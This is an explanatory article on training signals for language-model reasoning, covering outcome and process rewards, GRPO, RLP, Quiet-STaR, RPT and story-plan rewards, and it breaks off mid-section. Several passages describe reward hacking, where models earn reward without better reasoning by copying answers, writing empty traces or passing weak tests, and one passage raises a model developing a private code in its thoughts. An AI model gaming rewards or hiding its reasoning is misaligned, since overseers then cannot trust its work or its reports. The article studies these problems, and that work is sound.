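# Training signals for the quality of reasoning: prediction, compression and verifiability

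## Rewarding answers, rewarding reasoning, and what good reasoning means

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. It writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Many current models write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. It can range from one line to tens of thousands of tokens.

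To train a model to reason, developers need a numerical score for each attempt. Most use an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. A verifier checks this. In mathematics, it is usually a short program that compares the answer with a reference answer in the training data, and in programming, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. A process reward instead scores the reasoning trace or its individual steps.

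*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented example of the outcome approach. DeepSeek rewarded the paper's first model, R1-Zero, for correct final answers and for putting its working between the right tags, regardless of what the working contained. During training, the share of problems it solved at the first attempt on AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Outcome rewards clearly improve answers, but whether they also improve the reasoning depends on how training updates the model.

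### One update step

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule for choosing the next token, and adjusts the policy to make high-reward text more likely. At each training step, R1-Zero received 32 questions and wrote 16 traces for each. The verifier scored every trace, and the training program compared the traces that answered the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced this form of comparison, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

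The result of the comparison is the advantage: a trace's reward minus the average reward of the traces for the same question. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so that for trace *i* in a group of *G*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The program raises the probability of the tokens in traces with a positive advantage and lowers it in traces with a negative one. The size of the change is proportional to the advantage, within a limit on how far the policy may move at once. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that under an outcome reward, every token in a trace gets the same advantage. Training therefore pushes the probabilities of a good step and a mistake in the same trace in the same direction.

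Suppose the question is to reduce 16/64 to its lowest terms, and the model writes four traces.

| Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide top and bottom by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| Strike out the 6 on top and the 6 below | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| Divide top and bottom by 4 | 4/16 | 0 | −1 |
| 16 goes into 64 three times | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. Striking out digits is not a valid operation on fractions and gives the right answer here by coincidence, but the update reinforces it as strongly as the valid division by 16. Dividing by 4 is correct but incomplete, and the update discourages it as strongly as the false statement about 64.

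On 36/64, the digit-striking habit produces 3/4 instead of the right answer, 9/16, so the outcome reward discourages the habit instead of reinforcing it. Training on enough varied fractions may correct the fault, but not if the shortcut usually works on them. The model also learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, because every advantage is then zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

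### How often right answers rest on faulty steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a natural-language task. Their 70-billion-parameter model got about a fifth of its grade-school problems wrong, so the work is now mainly of historical interest, but others still discuss the question in the terms it set.

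For outcome supervision, they prompted the model with five worked examples, sampled 96 solutions to each training problem and trained the model on those with the right final answer. This procedure, called expert iteration, imitates successes and has no counterpart to a negative advantage. For process supervision, they trained the same base model to imitate the full human-written solutions in the dataset. Human raters then looked for the first major mistake in 200 right-answer solutions from each model. A major mistake was a step that contained wrong information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution.

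| Supervision | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome | outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process | outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process | process-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Outcome supervision and process supervision produced nearly the same number of right answers. But a fifth of the right answers under outcome supervision had at least one faulty step in their reasoning, compared with roughly a ninth under process supervision. One faulty solution was for a problem that asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that there are two days in a day, multiplied six by two, and correctly answered 12.

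These percentages are rough. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if we count only the mistakes that both raters marked, and rises to 31.7% if we count those that either rater marked. The range for process supervision, 4.8% to 18.0%, overlaps heavily with this one. It is also hard to attribute the gap to the reward alone, because one model had trained on thousands of human solutions and the other had been given only five. When Uesato and colleagues applied the outcome procedure to the model that had already learned from human solutions, wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, and right answers with faulty working went from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not a statistically significant change. Much of the gap may therefore come from the starting point, since outcome supervision did little to repair bad working and little visible damage to good working.

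The reward models in the table are trained to score solutions, and were used here to pick the best of 96. The outcome-trained one learned only from labels for the final answer, yet its ratings of individual steps agreed with human labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Also using this reward model in training, in place of a simple check of the final answer, cut the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. The researchers warn against generalising, since a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, while in other fields bad behaviour may well help to produce a good-looking outcome.

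Newer models still have this problem. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, call a trace a flawed positive if its answer is right but at least one of its steps is logically invalid. Across three models, they found that 20% to 40% of right-answer traces were flawed. When they trained one model with outcome rewards, the ratio stayed at around 30% even as accuracy rose. The exact level depends on the judge, which was another language model, and they report that weaker judges tend to flag trivial issues such as an unsimplified fraction. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts steps instead of whole traces. In 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model, 18.2% of the steps in right-answer solutions were wrong but earned the same reward as the correct steps. In the wrong-answer solutions, 49.9% of the steps were correct but received the same penalty as the errors.

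*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) identifies several kinds of faulty reasoning, including "miracle steps" (the right answer appears without a derivation that leads to it), neglected preconditions for an operation, and assumptions that the model never verifies. Rewarding derivations according to a rubric reduced the number of miracle steps in the paper's sample from 175 to 50.

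*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that outcome rewards encourage correct reasoning even though they don't assess it. In its experiments, trained models outperformed their untrained versions even when a success required a verifier model to accept both the answer and the working. In the fractions example, a sound method reaches the right answer more often than a lucky one, so it collects more positive advantage over many questions. The paper's theory covers the training questions and does not guarantee that the effect carries over to others. Its argument is compatible with a flawed-positive ratio that stays near 30%, provided enough shortcuts keep producing right answers. Ding and colleagues add that flawed traces speed up learning early on, when the model can rarely produce a fully correct one. In their trials,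 penalising such traces from the start slowed the first gains but led to better competition scores later.

### Four criteria of good reasoning

"Faulty step" covers only one way in which reasoning can be bad. Four criteria are useful for comparing rewards.

Validity means that each step is true or follows from what comes before it. The digit-striking trace is invalid, but that may be its only flaw. It is short, a reader can follow it to 1/4, and the model may really have used it.

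Causal importance means that the model's answer depends on the trace it wrote. A capable model can answer 7 × 8 immediately, without writing any steps. If it first writes "7 × 4 = 28, and 28 × 2 = 56", each step is valid, but the answer may not depend on them. Reading the trace can't show whether it does, so one has to alter the trace, for instance by cutting it short or changing the 28 to 29, and see whether the answer changes.

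Sufficiency means that a reader can reach the answer from the trace alone. Suppose a weaker model writes only "28 so far" and then answers 56, and that changing the 28 changes its answer. The trace is causally important but not sufficient, because a reader who sees only those words cannot know what remains to be done. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* and find that outcome rewards do not reliably improve either property.

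Economy means that the trace contains no more than the task needs. A model that finds 7 × 8 by adding seven eights and then repeats the sum to check it can satisfy the other three criteria and still fail this one. But a strong model may need no working for a problem on which a student needs six lines, so a trace that is economical for the model can be too short for the reader.

The training update may favor longer reasoning. A common version of GRPO divides each trace's contribution by its length, so the same negative advantage penalizes each token less in a long wrong trace than in a short one. *OR Else* (2026) reports that a variant called Dr. GRPO corrected an optimization bias toward longer responses. R1-Zero's traces also grew steadily during training. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as the model learning to use more thinking time. Accuracy rose as well, which supports that interpretation,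 but longer traces alone are poor evidence of better reasoning.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, use different categories, scoring traces for confidence, relevance and coherence. Relevance and coherence overlap with validity. Confidence is a property of the model's probabilities.

### Log-probability and code length

A model assigns a probability to a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The product quickly becomes tiny, so researchers use its logarithm, which turns the multiplication into addition. This log-probability is zero if the model assigns the text probability 1 and negative otherwise, and values closer to zero mean better predictions.

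The same number measures length. To tell someone which of four equally likely things happened takes two binary digits, since 00, 01, 10 and 11 cover the cases. For two equally likely things one digit is enough. In general, under the best possible code, an event of probability *p* costs

$$-\log_2 p \ \text{ bits}$$

so an event of probability 0.25 costs two bits and an event of probability 0.5 costs one. Raising *p* from 0.25 to 0.5 saves one bit. Individual events can cost fractions of a bit, and practical coding methods come within a couple of bits of the ideal total for a whole text.

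Take a reference answer of three tokens to which a model gives probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The product is 1/64 and the cost is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 bits. Now put a reasoning trace in front of the answer, and suppose each token's probability becomes 1/2. The product is 1/8 and the cost 3 bits. The trace has an information gain of 3 bits, meaning that the log-probability of the known text rose by 3 when the trace joined the context. One can describe this as better prediction of the answer or as better compression of it. They are the same quantity with the sign reversed. (Training software generally uses natural logarithms, which changes the unit and nothing else.)

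The 3-bit gain does not count the bits needed to send the trace. If the sender also had to transmit a 200-bit trace, the total description length would go up by 197 bits. A reward based on information gain alone therefore does not penalize long traces.

It also matters whether the probability is measured on known text or on the model's own output. The confidence score of Wang and colleagues uses the probability that the model gives to its own trace and answer, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. Selecting traces by that score alone gave slightly fewer right answers than picking at random (65.4% against 67.2% for one 8-billion-parameter model, and 83.2% against 84.9% for another).

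### Families of signal, and reward hacking

Proposals for rewarding reasoning fall into three families. Prediction signals reward a reasoning trace for raising the log-probability of a known text, such as the next words of a document or a reference answer. Economy signals reward a trace for being short, or for steps that each make progress toward the answer. Verifiability signals reward a trace whose steps or claims pass a check by a rule, a proof assistant, another model or a reader.

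All of these signals are proxies for good reasoning, and all are open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. A trace that copies the reference answer has a large information gain but contains no reasoning. If the reward favors short traces, an empty trace scores highest.

Some writers use the term for any undeserved reward that training reinforces. *ContextRL* (2026) applies it to a physics question about magnets in a picture, where the model mistook two facing south poles for a north pole facing a south pole and so wrongly concluded that this pair attracts, but still chose the right option. It seems better to distinguish an undeserved reward from a policy that has learned to seek such rewards, because the remedies differ. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 cases in which a weak set of tests rewarded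 a program that a stricter set rejected. An audit confirmed that about 48% of the programs were wrong (uncertainty range 36% to 61%); the others included adequate code that a defective strict test had rejected. The paper describes this as selection rather than learning, because the weak tests rewarded wrong programs that happened to be among the samples.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek used plain rules because neural reward models, whether they scored outcomes or individual reasoning steps, were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. For general tasks, which rules could not score, DeepSeek used a reward model of human preferences, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage, because longer exposure risked hacking.

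A rule that checks the final answer is hard to fool but ignores the reasoning, and a score for the reasoning usually has to come from a learned model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, conclude that process reward models, which score individual steps, may be severely hacked when they supply the reward during training. A school mathematics experiment in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found a similar problem. A half-billion-parameter model trained only on process reward frequently wrote long chains of steps that looked plausible individually but contradicted each other. The model was very small and another language model labelled the errors, so the result may not hold for larger systems.

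## Thoughts rewarded for predicting the next word of ordinary text

Outcome rewards need questions with known answers, which are much scarcer than ordinary documents. But ordinary text can also be used to check predictions, because wherever we cut a document off, we know which word comes next. A model can reason about that word before predicting it, and training can reward the reasoning for making the correct word more probable.

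In ordinary pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict each token directly from the text before it. The methods in this section add a reasoning trace, often called a thought, between the text and the prediction. The reference answer comes from the text itself, so in principle these methods can use any document.

### Quiet-STaR

In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write a short thought after every token of a web page. The method did not use questions, unlike the earlier STaR (2022), which trained a model on its own reasoning whenever it led to the right answer to a question.

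Generating a thought for every token one after another would take too long, so the program generated the thoughts in parallel, basing each one only on the preceding text and the thought's own earlier tokens. A small added network, the mixing head, set how much weight to give the prediction made after the thought relative to the one made without it. An untrained model's thoughts make its predictions worse, and the mixing head limits this effect until the thoughts improve.

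The program sampled several thoughts at each position. The reward for thought *i* was

$$r_i = \log p_i(\text{next } n \text{ tokens}) - \log \bar{p}(\text{next } n \text{ tokens})$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the real continuation after that thought and $\bar{p}$ is the average over all the thoughts at that position. Scoring several tokens ahead makes the reward depend less on the author's exact choice of the next word. Zelikman's team also ignored negative rewards, which made training more stable but may have introduced some bias.

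After training on mathematical and technical web pages, but not on the tests themselves, the model answered more questions correctly. When it answered directly, its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions. When it also wrote out its working and took a majority vote over eight attempts, the same training raised its accuracy on 128 GSM8K problems from 40.6% to 47.7%. Training on general web text produced smaller gains, to 8.1% on GSM8K and 42.6% on CommonsenseQA.

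Averaged over all tokens, the thoughts hardly improved prediction, because most tokens are easy to predict without them. For example, almost any model will predict "ing" after "the person is run-". The thoughts helped mainly with difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof.

Zelikman and colleagues point out that a perfect language model would gain nothing from thoughts, because it would already give every continuation its correct probability. The reward therefore measures how much a thought helps a particular, imperfect model. They also warn that we cannot know whether the thoughts reflect the model's internal processing, and that nothing prevents the model from learning biased or harmful reasoning that helps prediction.

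### How RLP scores a thought

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a paper led by researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, used much longer thoughts and far fewer of them. Their program picks one token at random in each document. From the text before that token, the model writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each. The program places each thought after the text and records the probability that the model now gives to the real next token. It also records the probability that a second model gives to the same token without any thought. The reward for a thought *c* is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

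$$r(c) = \log p_c(x) - \log p_0(x)$$

Here $x$ is the real next token, $p_c$ gives the current model's probabilities after the text and the thought, and $p_0$ gives the second model's probabilities after the text alone. This is the information gain from the previous section, except that the two probabilities come from slightly different models.

The second model is a slowly updated copy of the first. After each training step, its new weights are 99.9% of its old weights plus 0.1% of the first model's. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that a frozen copy would fall too far behind to be a fair comparison, and that a copy with no lag would push the reward toward zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

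The advantage compares each thought with the others in its group of *G*:

$$A_i = \frac{G}{G-1}\left(r_i - \bar{r}\right)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward. This works out to the thought's reward minus the average reward of the other thoughts. Unlike GRPO, the formula does not divide by the standard deviation. If every thought gives the real token a probability of about 0.99, the differences are tiny and so is the update. Dividing by the standard deviation would have blown those differences up to the same size as any others.

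Suppose the copy gives the real token a probability of 0.10 without thinking, and the model writes four thoughts. The logarithms are base 2, so the rewards are in bits.

| Thought | Probability of the real token | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | +2 | +2 |
| B | 0.10 | 0 | −0.67 |
| C | 0.05 | −1 | −2 |
| D | 0.20 | +1 | +0.67 |

Thought A quadrupled the probability, a gain of 2 bits. Thought B left it unchanged, but the other three thoughts averaged +0.67 bits, so B's advantage is negative. The program makes the tokens of A and D more probable and those of B and C less probable. As with outcome rewards, every token in a thought receives the same advantage, so a false sentence in thought A is reinforced along with the rest.

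RLP updates the model only through the tokens of the thoughts. It treats the reward as a fixed number and includes no ordinary next-token training, so it trains the model to write thoughts that improve its predictions of the real next token, but does not train those predictions directly. They can still change as a side effect, because the same network writes the thoughts and makes the predictions.

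The no-thought baseline shows whether thinking helped at all, but it cancels out of the update. If the copy in our example had given the token a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.10, all four rewards and their average would go up by 1 bit, so the advantages would be unchanged. The resulting update is close to that of Quiet-STaR, which compared thoughts only with each other.

A thought can therefore have a positive advantage even if it makes the prediction worse than no thought would, as long as the others in its group are worse still. Hatamizadeh and colleagues defend this by arguing, reasonably, that moving probability toward the least harmful thought still raises the expected reward. In their numerical example, four thoughts have rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30, and one update raises the expected reward from −0.550 to −0.528. By the third round, the best thought has become helpful,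 with a reward of +0.05, but they assumed the later rewards, so the example does not show that harmful thoughts become helpful in practice.

### Expected reward and cross-entropy

The reward for a single token depends partly on luck, since a sensible thought may precede an unusual word. On average, however, the reward has an exact meaning. Cross-entropy is the average cost of encoding the real next token with a model's predictions:

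$$\text{CE}(p^*, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*}\left[-\log q(x)\right]$$

where $p^*$ gives the true frequencies of the tokens that can follow this text and *q* gives the model's probabilities. Averaging both terms of the reward over the possible next tokens gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*}\left[r(c)\right] = \text{CE}(p^*, p_0) - \text{CE}(p^*, p_c)$$

The expected reward of a thought is therefore the number of bits it saves, on average, in encoding the next token.

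This reward penalizes overconfidence. Suppose the next word in a weather report is "rain" 60% of the time and "snow" 40% of the time, and the baseline gives each word a probability of 0.5. A thought that moves the probabilities to 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for snow gains 0.85 bits if the word is "rain" but loses 2.32 bits if it is "snow", so its expected reward is −0.42 bits. A thought that moves them to the true values, 0.6 and 0.4, has an expected reward of +0.03 bits, the highest possible. The confidence score in the previous section relies on the model's own output, so it does not penalize overconfidence in this way.

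The identity also depends on the model writing its thought before the real token enters the context, so that it cannot copy the token. A model that has memorised the document could still earn a large reward by reciting it instead of reasoning, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues report no case of this.

They also prove that the expected reward is a lower bound on what the model could gain by pooling several thoughts. In the four-thought example, the average reward is 0.5 bits. If the model instead averaged its four probabilities, it would give the real token a probability of 0.1875, a gain of 0.91 bits over the baseline. The two gains are equal only when every thought leads to the same prediction, for instance because the model ignores the thoughts.

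### Rewards for matching the text

Four months before RLP, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), in which the model reasons and then predicts how the text continues. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise. They argue that such a simple rule leaves little room for reward hacking.

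But a match-or-nothing reward discards information. Suppose the model samples one prediction after each of the four thoughts above. The predictions match the real token with probability 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20 respectively, so all four miss about 41% of the time. When they do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, whereas RLP would have ranked all four thoughts. RPT also does not encourage accurate probabilities, since the best policy in the weather report is to answer "rain" every time.

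Dong and colleagues reduced the waste by using a small model to filter out tokens that were easy to predict from their training data, 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. They started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1, but its reasoning did not suit the task at first. On the easiest of their three test sets, it predicted 41.60% of tokens correctly when it answered directly, but only 3.31% when it reasoned first. RPT raised the second figure to 45.11%. On the hardest set, accuracy was 20.43% for direct prediction and 23.75% for the trained model with reasoning. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting reasoning that had made predictions worse, and the net gain over not reasoning was three to four percentage points.

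RPT also helped later training on questions with checkable answers. That training raised the RPT model's score on a test of 200 questions from 56.3% to 58.3%, and the original model's from 51.2% to 52.7%. Ordinary next-token training on the same mathematical text cut the original model's score from 51.2% to 10.7%. A plausible reason is that the published solutions contain none of the long working the model had learned to write.

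Both methods so far depend on the author's exact words. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, a September 2025 paper from the Chinese company Tencent, Li, Li and colleagues instead rewarded predictions of whole sentences for matching the text's meaning. The model reasons and then predicts the next sentence, or fills in a missing one from the text on both sides. A second language model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction means the same as the beginning of the real continuation, and 0 if it doesn't. The second model is given several of the real sentences, because the first model often predicted more than one and a strict comparison with only the first real sentence rejected good predictions.

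Li's team first taught the models to follow instructions, then measured what the new reward added. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 20.6% to 27.2% on the 2024 AIME competition. The AIME gain shrank from 6.6 points to 2.3 after further training with outcome rewards, when the model scored 29.9%, compared with 27.6% for the model that had skipped the sentence-prediction stage.

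Rewarding meaning instead of wording clearly improves what the signal measures. But it brings back a learned judge, which DeepSeek avoided for fear of reward hacking. Li and colleagues leave that judge to classify whether two sentences mean the same thing.

### Benchmark results for RLP

Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested RLP mainly on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and on NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. They compared it with ordinary next-token training before and after all the models went through the same post-training, which consisted of imitating worked solutions and then training with outcome rewards in mathematics. The figures are average benchmark scores in percent.

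| Model | Extra pretraining | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | none | 30.32 | 39.34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | next-token, 1 billion tokens | 30.85 | 39.90 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | RLP, 1 billion tokens | 36.03 | 42.51 |
| Nemotron 12B | next-token, about 200 billion tokens | 42.81 | 65.31 |
| Nemotron 12B | RLP, 250 million tokens | 61.32 | 68.09 |

RLP scores higher in every comparison, but the table shows its lead shrinking after post-training, although the NVIDIA team describes the gains as compounding. The lead over next-token training falls from 5.2 points to 2.6 on the small model and from 18.5 to 2.8 on the large one. The later figures probably better measure what RLP adds, because by then every model had learned to write out its reasoning. Before post-training, RLP may simply be teaching a model to think before it answers, which other methods also teach.

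The results for the 12-billion-parameter model support this reading. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 54.12% to 78.76% after RLP on only 250 million tokens. The model is unlikely to have acquired that much knowledge from so little text, and more likely learned to make better use of what it knew. Post-training without RLP raised its MMLU score to 73.55%. The team also applied RLP to an earlier version of the model that had completed only a fifth of its pretraining, and its GSM8K score rose from 29.56% to 81.42%.

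The 12-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70.63% to 57.19% on AMC23, a set of competition problems, and from 79.95% to 78.68% on MATH500. After post-training, the RLP model led on both tests. On the science tests, it led by 5.6 points when the models always chose the most probable token, but trailed by 2.0 points when they sampled their answers at random, with scores averaged over four runs.

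Before post-training, RLP's lead over next-token training on the small model came mostly from the multiple-choice tests. RLP led by only about one point in mathematics but by 14 points on MMLU, and more than half of the MMLU gap arose because next-token training had lowered the model's score.

The overall score in the table is the mean of one mathematics score and two science scores, one measured with sampling and one without, so science counts double. The small model's mathematics average also appears to contain an error, since it equals the sum of five scores divided by six. Dividing by five raises RLP's overall score from 36.03 to 38.14 and that of next-token training from 30.85 to 32.90, which is the figure in the paper's appendix. RLP leads by about five points either way.

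RLP does more computation per document than next-token training, because the model has to write 16 thoughts. To compensate, Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained the next-token model on 6 billion tokens of a reasoning dataset and the RLP model on 170 million. The RLP model still scored higher, at 43.36% against 38.04%. The comparison favored next-token training, because they counted writing a token as the same amount of computation as training on one, when training takes about three times as much arithmetic. However, an RLP step took 2.25 times as long as a step of supervised training.

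They also compared RLP with RPT on the small Qwen3 model. When both methods read the same number of input tokens, RLP scored 43.35% and RPT 41.69%, although RPT was rewarded on many more tokens per document. When both were rewarded on the same number of tokens, RLP scored 42.86% and RPT 35.68%. The main text gives the relative improvement as 20.12%, which matches these scores, but the appendix gives it as 16.23%.

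The second result in particular may understate what RPT can do. Dong and colleagues designed it for a model that already reasoned well. A small base model will rarely predict a hard token exactly, so many of its groups would contain no correct prediction and provide no training signal. This is a disadvantage of RPT for base models, but the comparison does not show which method is better for a stronger model.

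These results required surprisingly few rewarded tokens. The RLP paper describes its reward as dense, meaning that it is available at every position in a text, but the experiments used only one position per document. Training for 200 steps with 512 documents each therefore rewarded 102,400 tokens, and it raised the small model's average score, excluding AIME, from 34.19% to 43.36%. This again suggests that the training brought out abilities the model already had.

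### What the reward leaves unchecked

Neither RLP nor Quiet-STaR checks whether a thought is true. In an example from Zelikman and colleagues, a web page asked for the product of a reaction between magnesium and nitrogen. The model wrote in its thought that the equation for the reaction was "Mg + N₂ →", which is unfinished and lacks the factor of 3 that magnesium needs. The thought still helped the model predict that the next words would be about heating the metal, apparently because it emphasized magnesium.

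A thought can also earn a reward without containing any reasoning. Hatamizadeh and colleagues illustrate RLP's thoughts with a news report on a school ornament competition that breaks off at "The four winning classes will". The thought identifies the article as being about contest logistics, predicts that the next sentence will add a detail such as what the winners receive, and recommends keeping a neutral news tone. Recognising a text's genre and tone helps predict it. But the only testable claim here is the guess about the next sentence, and even that overlooks that the current sentence is unfinished.

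The researchers read 50 randomly chosen thoughts and judged the reasoning to be of consistently high quality, citing correct grammar and relevance to the context. But a thought can be grammatical and relevant and still contain invalid reasoning. Their other evidence is that benchmark scores improved, though as the previous section showed, right answers often come from faulty steps.

A more basic problem is that the reward favors thoughts that predict the text, even when the text is wrong. If a web page reduces 16/64 by striking out the sixes, a thought that anticipates the trick will earn more reward than one that divides the numerator and denominator by 16. This should be rare in carefully chosen mathematical text but could be common on ordinary web pages. These papers do not measure how often it happens. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection to ordinary pretraining in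 *From P(y|x) to P(y)*. They argue that it is hard to improve reasoning in a targeted way with a fixed collection of text, because the text differs from the tasks the model will later face. Their own method returns to rewarding correct answers.

RLP does better on causal importance. All 16 thoughts in a group precede the same token, so one thought can earn a higher reward than the others only if the model's prediction depends on the thought's content. Outcome rewards do not ensure this, because a model can be rewarded for an answer that does not depend on the trace it wrote. However, RLP ensures it only for the rewarded token, and the same model may not depend on each step it writes when it later answers an examination question.

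Sufficiency is less certain because the same model writes and reads the thought. In theory, the model could develop a private code of phrases that mean little to a person or another model but improve its own predictions. Hatamizadeh and colleagues did not observe this, and the 50 thoughts they read were in ordinary English. But readable English could still contain cues that only this model can use. Giving the thoughts to a different model could test for this. The story-plan reward in the next section goes further by using a frozen reader during training.

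Another theoretical concern is that the model could raise its reward by making the no-thought baseline worse. However, the baseline cancels out of the advantages, as the worked example showed, so training does not reward weakening it. RLP's inventors offer a weaker defence. They argue that the baseline is a lagging copy of the model, so the model would have to get worse first, which would lower its own reward. But the reward tests the current model only on its predictions after a thought. Its ability to predict without one could decline without lowering the reward, and the reported rewards would rise once the copy had followed. That rise would be misleading, but it would not change what the model learns.

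There is no sign that it happened. On Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the small model's cross-entropy fell from 1.77 to 1.50 (in natural-logarithm units) after RLP. The NVIDIA team also tried four update speeds for the copy. The speed they had chosen gave the best average, 39.54%, and the others gave between 38.82% and 39.21%, which the team takes as support for its choice. But if the program follows the published formula, the speed cannot affect training, and the differences are random variation between runs. They would then give a rough measure of the noise in these experiments, and RLP's lead of 2.6 points after post-training is much larger than that.

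The reward ignores length, so a thought of 2,000 tokens gets as much as a thought of 20 if the prediction is the same. The update also divides by length, as the common version of GRPO does, and so may favor long thoughts in the same way. When the team capped the length of the model's output during training, the average score was 11.50% with a cap of 64 tokens and 24.65% with 512, both below the untrained model's 34.03%. It reached 42.17% with 2,048 tokens, and doubling the cap again added almost nothing. Models trained under a tight cap probably learned to write too little to solve the test problems. Rewards based on the probability of a reference answer have sometimes made traces shrink almost to nothing rather than grow, as a later section describes.

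Prediction can also serve as a reward when a model doesn't write out its thoughts. *LoopRPT* (2026) adapts Reinforcement Pre-Training to looped models, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times before each prediction. The extra computation happens inside the network, so a reader has no written steps to check.

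## Story plans rewarded for making the real next chapter more likely

RLP scores a thought on a single token, and the same model writes and uses the thought. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) instead train a model to write a plan for the next chapter of a novel, and reward it by how much the plan helps a second, frozen model predict the real chapter. They call the task next-chapter prediction and the reward VR-CLI (Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement).

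A verifier cannot check fiction against a reference answer, because many chapters could follow the same story, and collecting enough human ratings to train a reward model would be expensive. VR-CLI needs only the books themselves. Gurung and Lapata explicitly assume that plans which make the published chapter more likely will also lead to better new chapters.

### Perplexity as a reward

A chapter has thousands of tokens, so its total log-probability depends heavily on its length. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over the *N* tokens of a text *y*:

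$$\text{PPL}(y) = 2^{-\frac{1}{N}\log_2 p(y)}$$

Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. A perplexity of 12 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

The frozen model, called the generator, computes the perplexity of the real chapter *y* twice, once from the story information *x* alone and once with the plan *a* added. The improvement is the percentage by which the plan lowers the perplexity:

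$$I = \left(1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x, a)}{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right) \times 100$$

Gurung and Lapata convert this percentage into a reward with four levels.

| Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|
| below 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to just under 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to just under 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

If the perplexity is 12.0 without the plan and 11.7 with it, the improvement is 2.5%, so the plan gets the full reward of 1. The reduction is only 0.037 bits per token, but over a chapter of 2,500 tokens, about the average in the paper's data, it adds up to an information gain of 91 bits.

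The low first threshold helps at the start of training, when large improvements are rare. Before training, plans from the larger of the two models made the real chapter slightly harder to predict, with an average improvement of −0.06%. The exact reward levels matter less than they seem to, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of 16 plans. For example, fifteen plans at 0.9 and one at 1 produce the same advantages as fifteen at 0 and one at 1.

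### What the model is told

Gurung and Lapata used 30 novels that they list as published in or after 2024, to reduce the chance that the models had already seen them. They used 22 books for training (1,004 chapters), four for validation (162 chapters) and four for testing (181 chapters). Splitting by book prevents a model from scoring well on the test by learning the style or plot of a particular novel.

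For each chapter, the model receives the previous chapter, a summary of the story so far, descriptions of the three main characters and an outline of the whole book. It also receives a synopsis of the chapter it has to plan, which averages about 7% of the chapter's length. The model therefore doesn't have to guess the main events. In one test chapter, the synopsis includes a character named Peter telling Carl that his son is missing, and the model has to work out how the scene might unfold.

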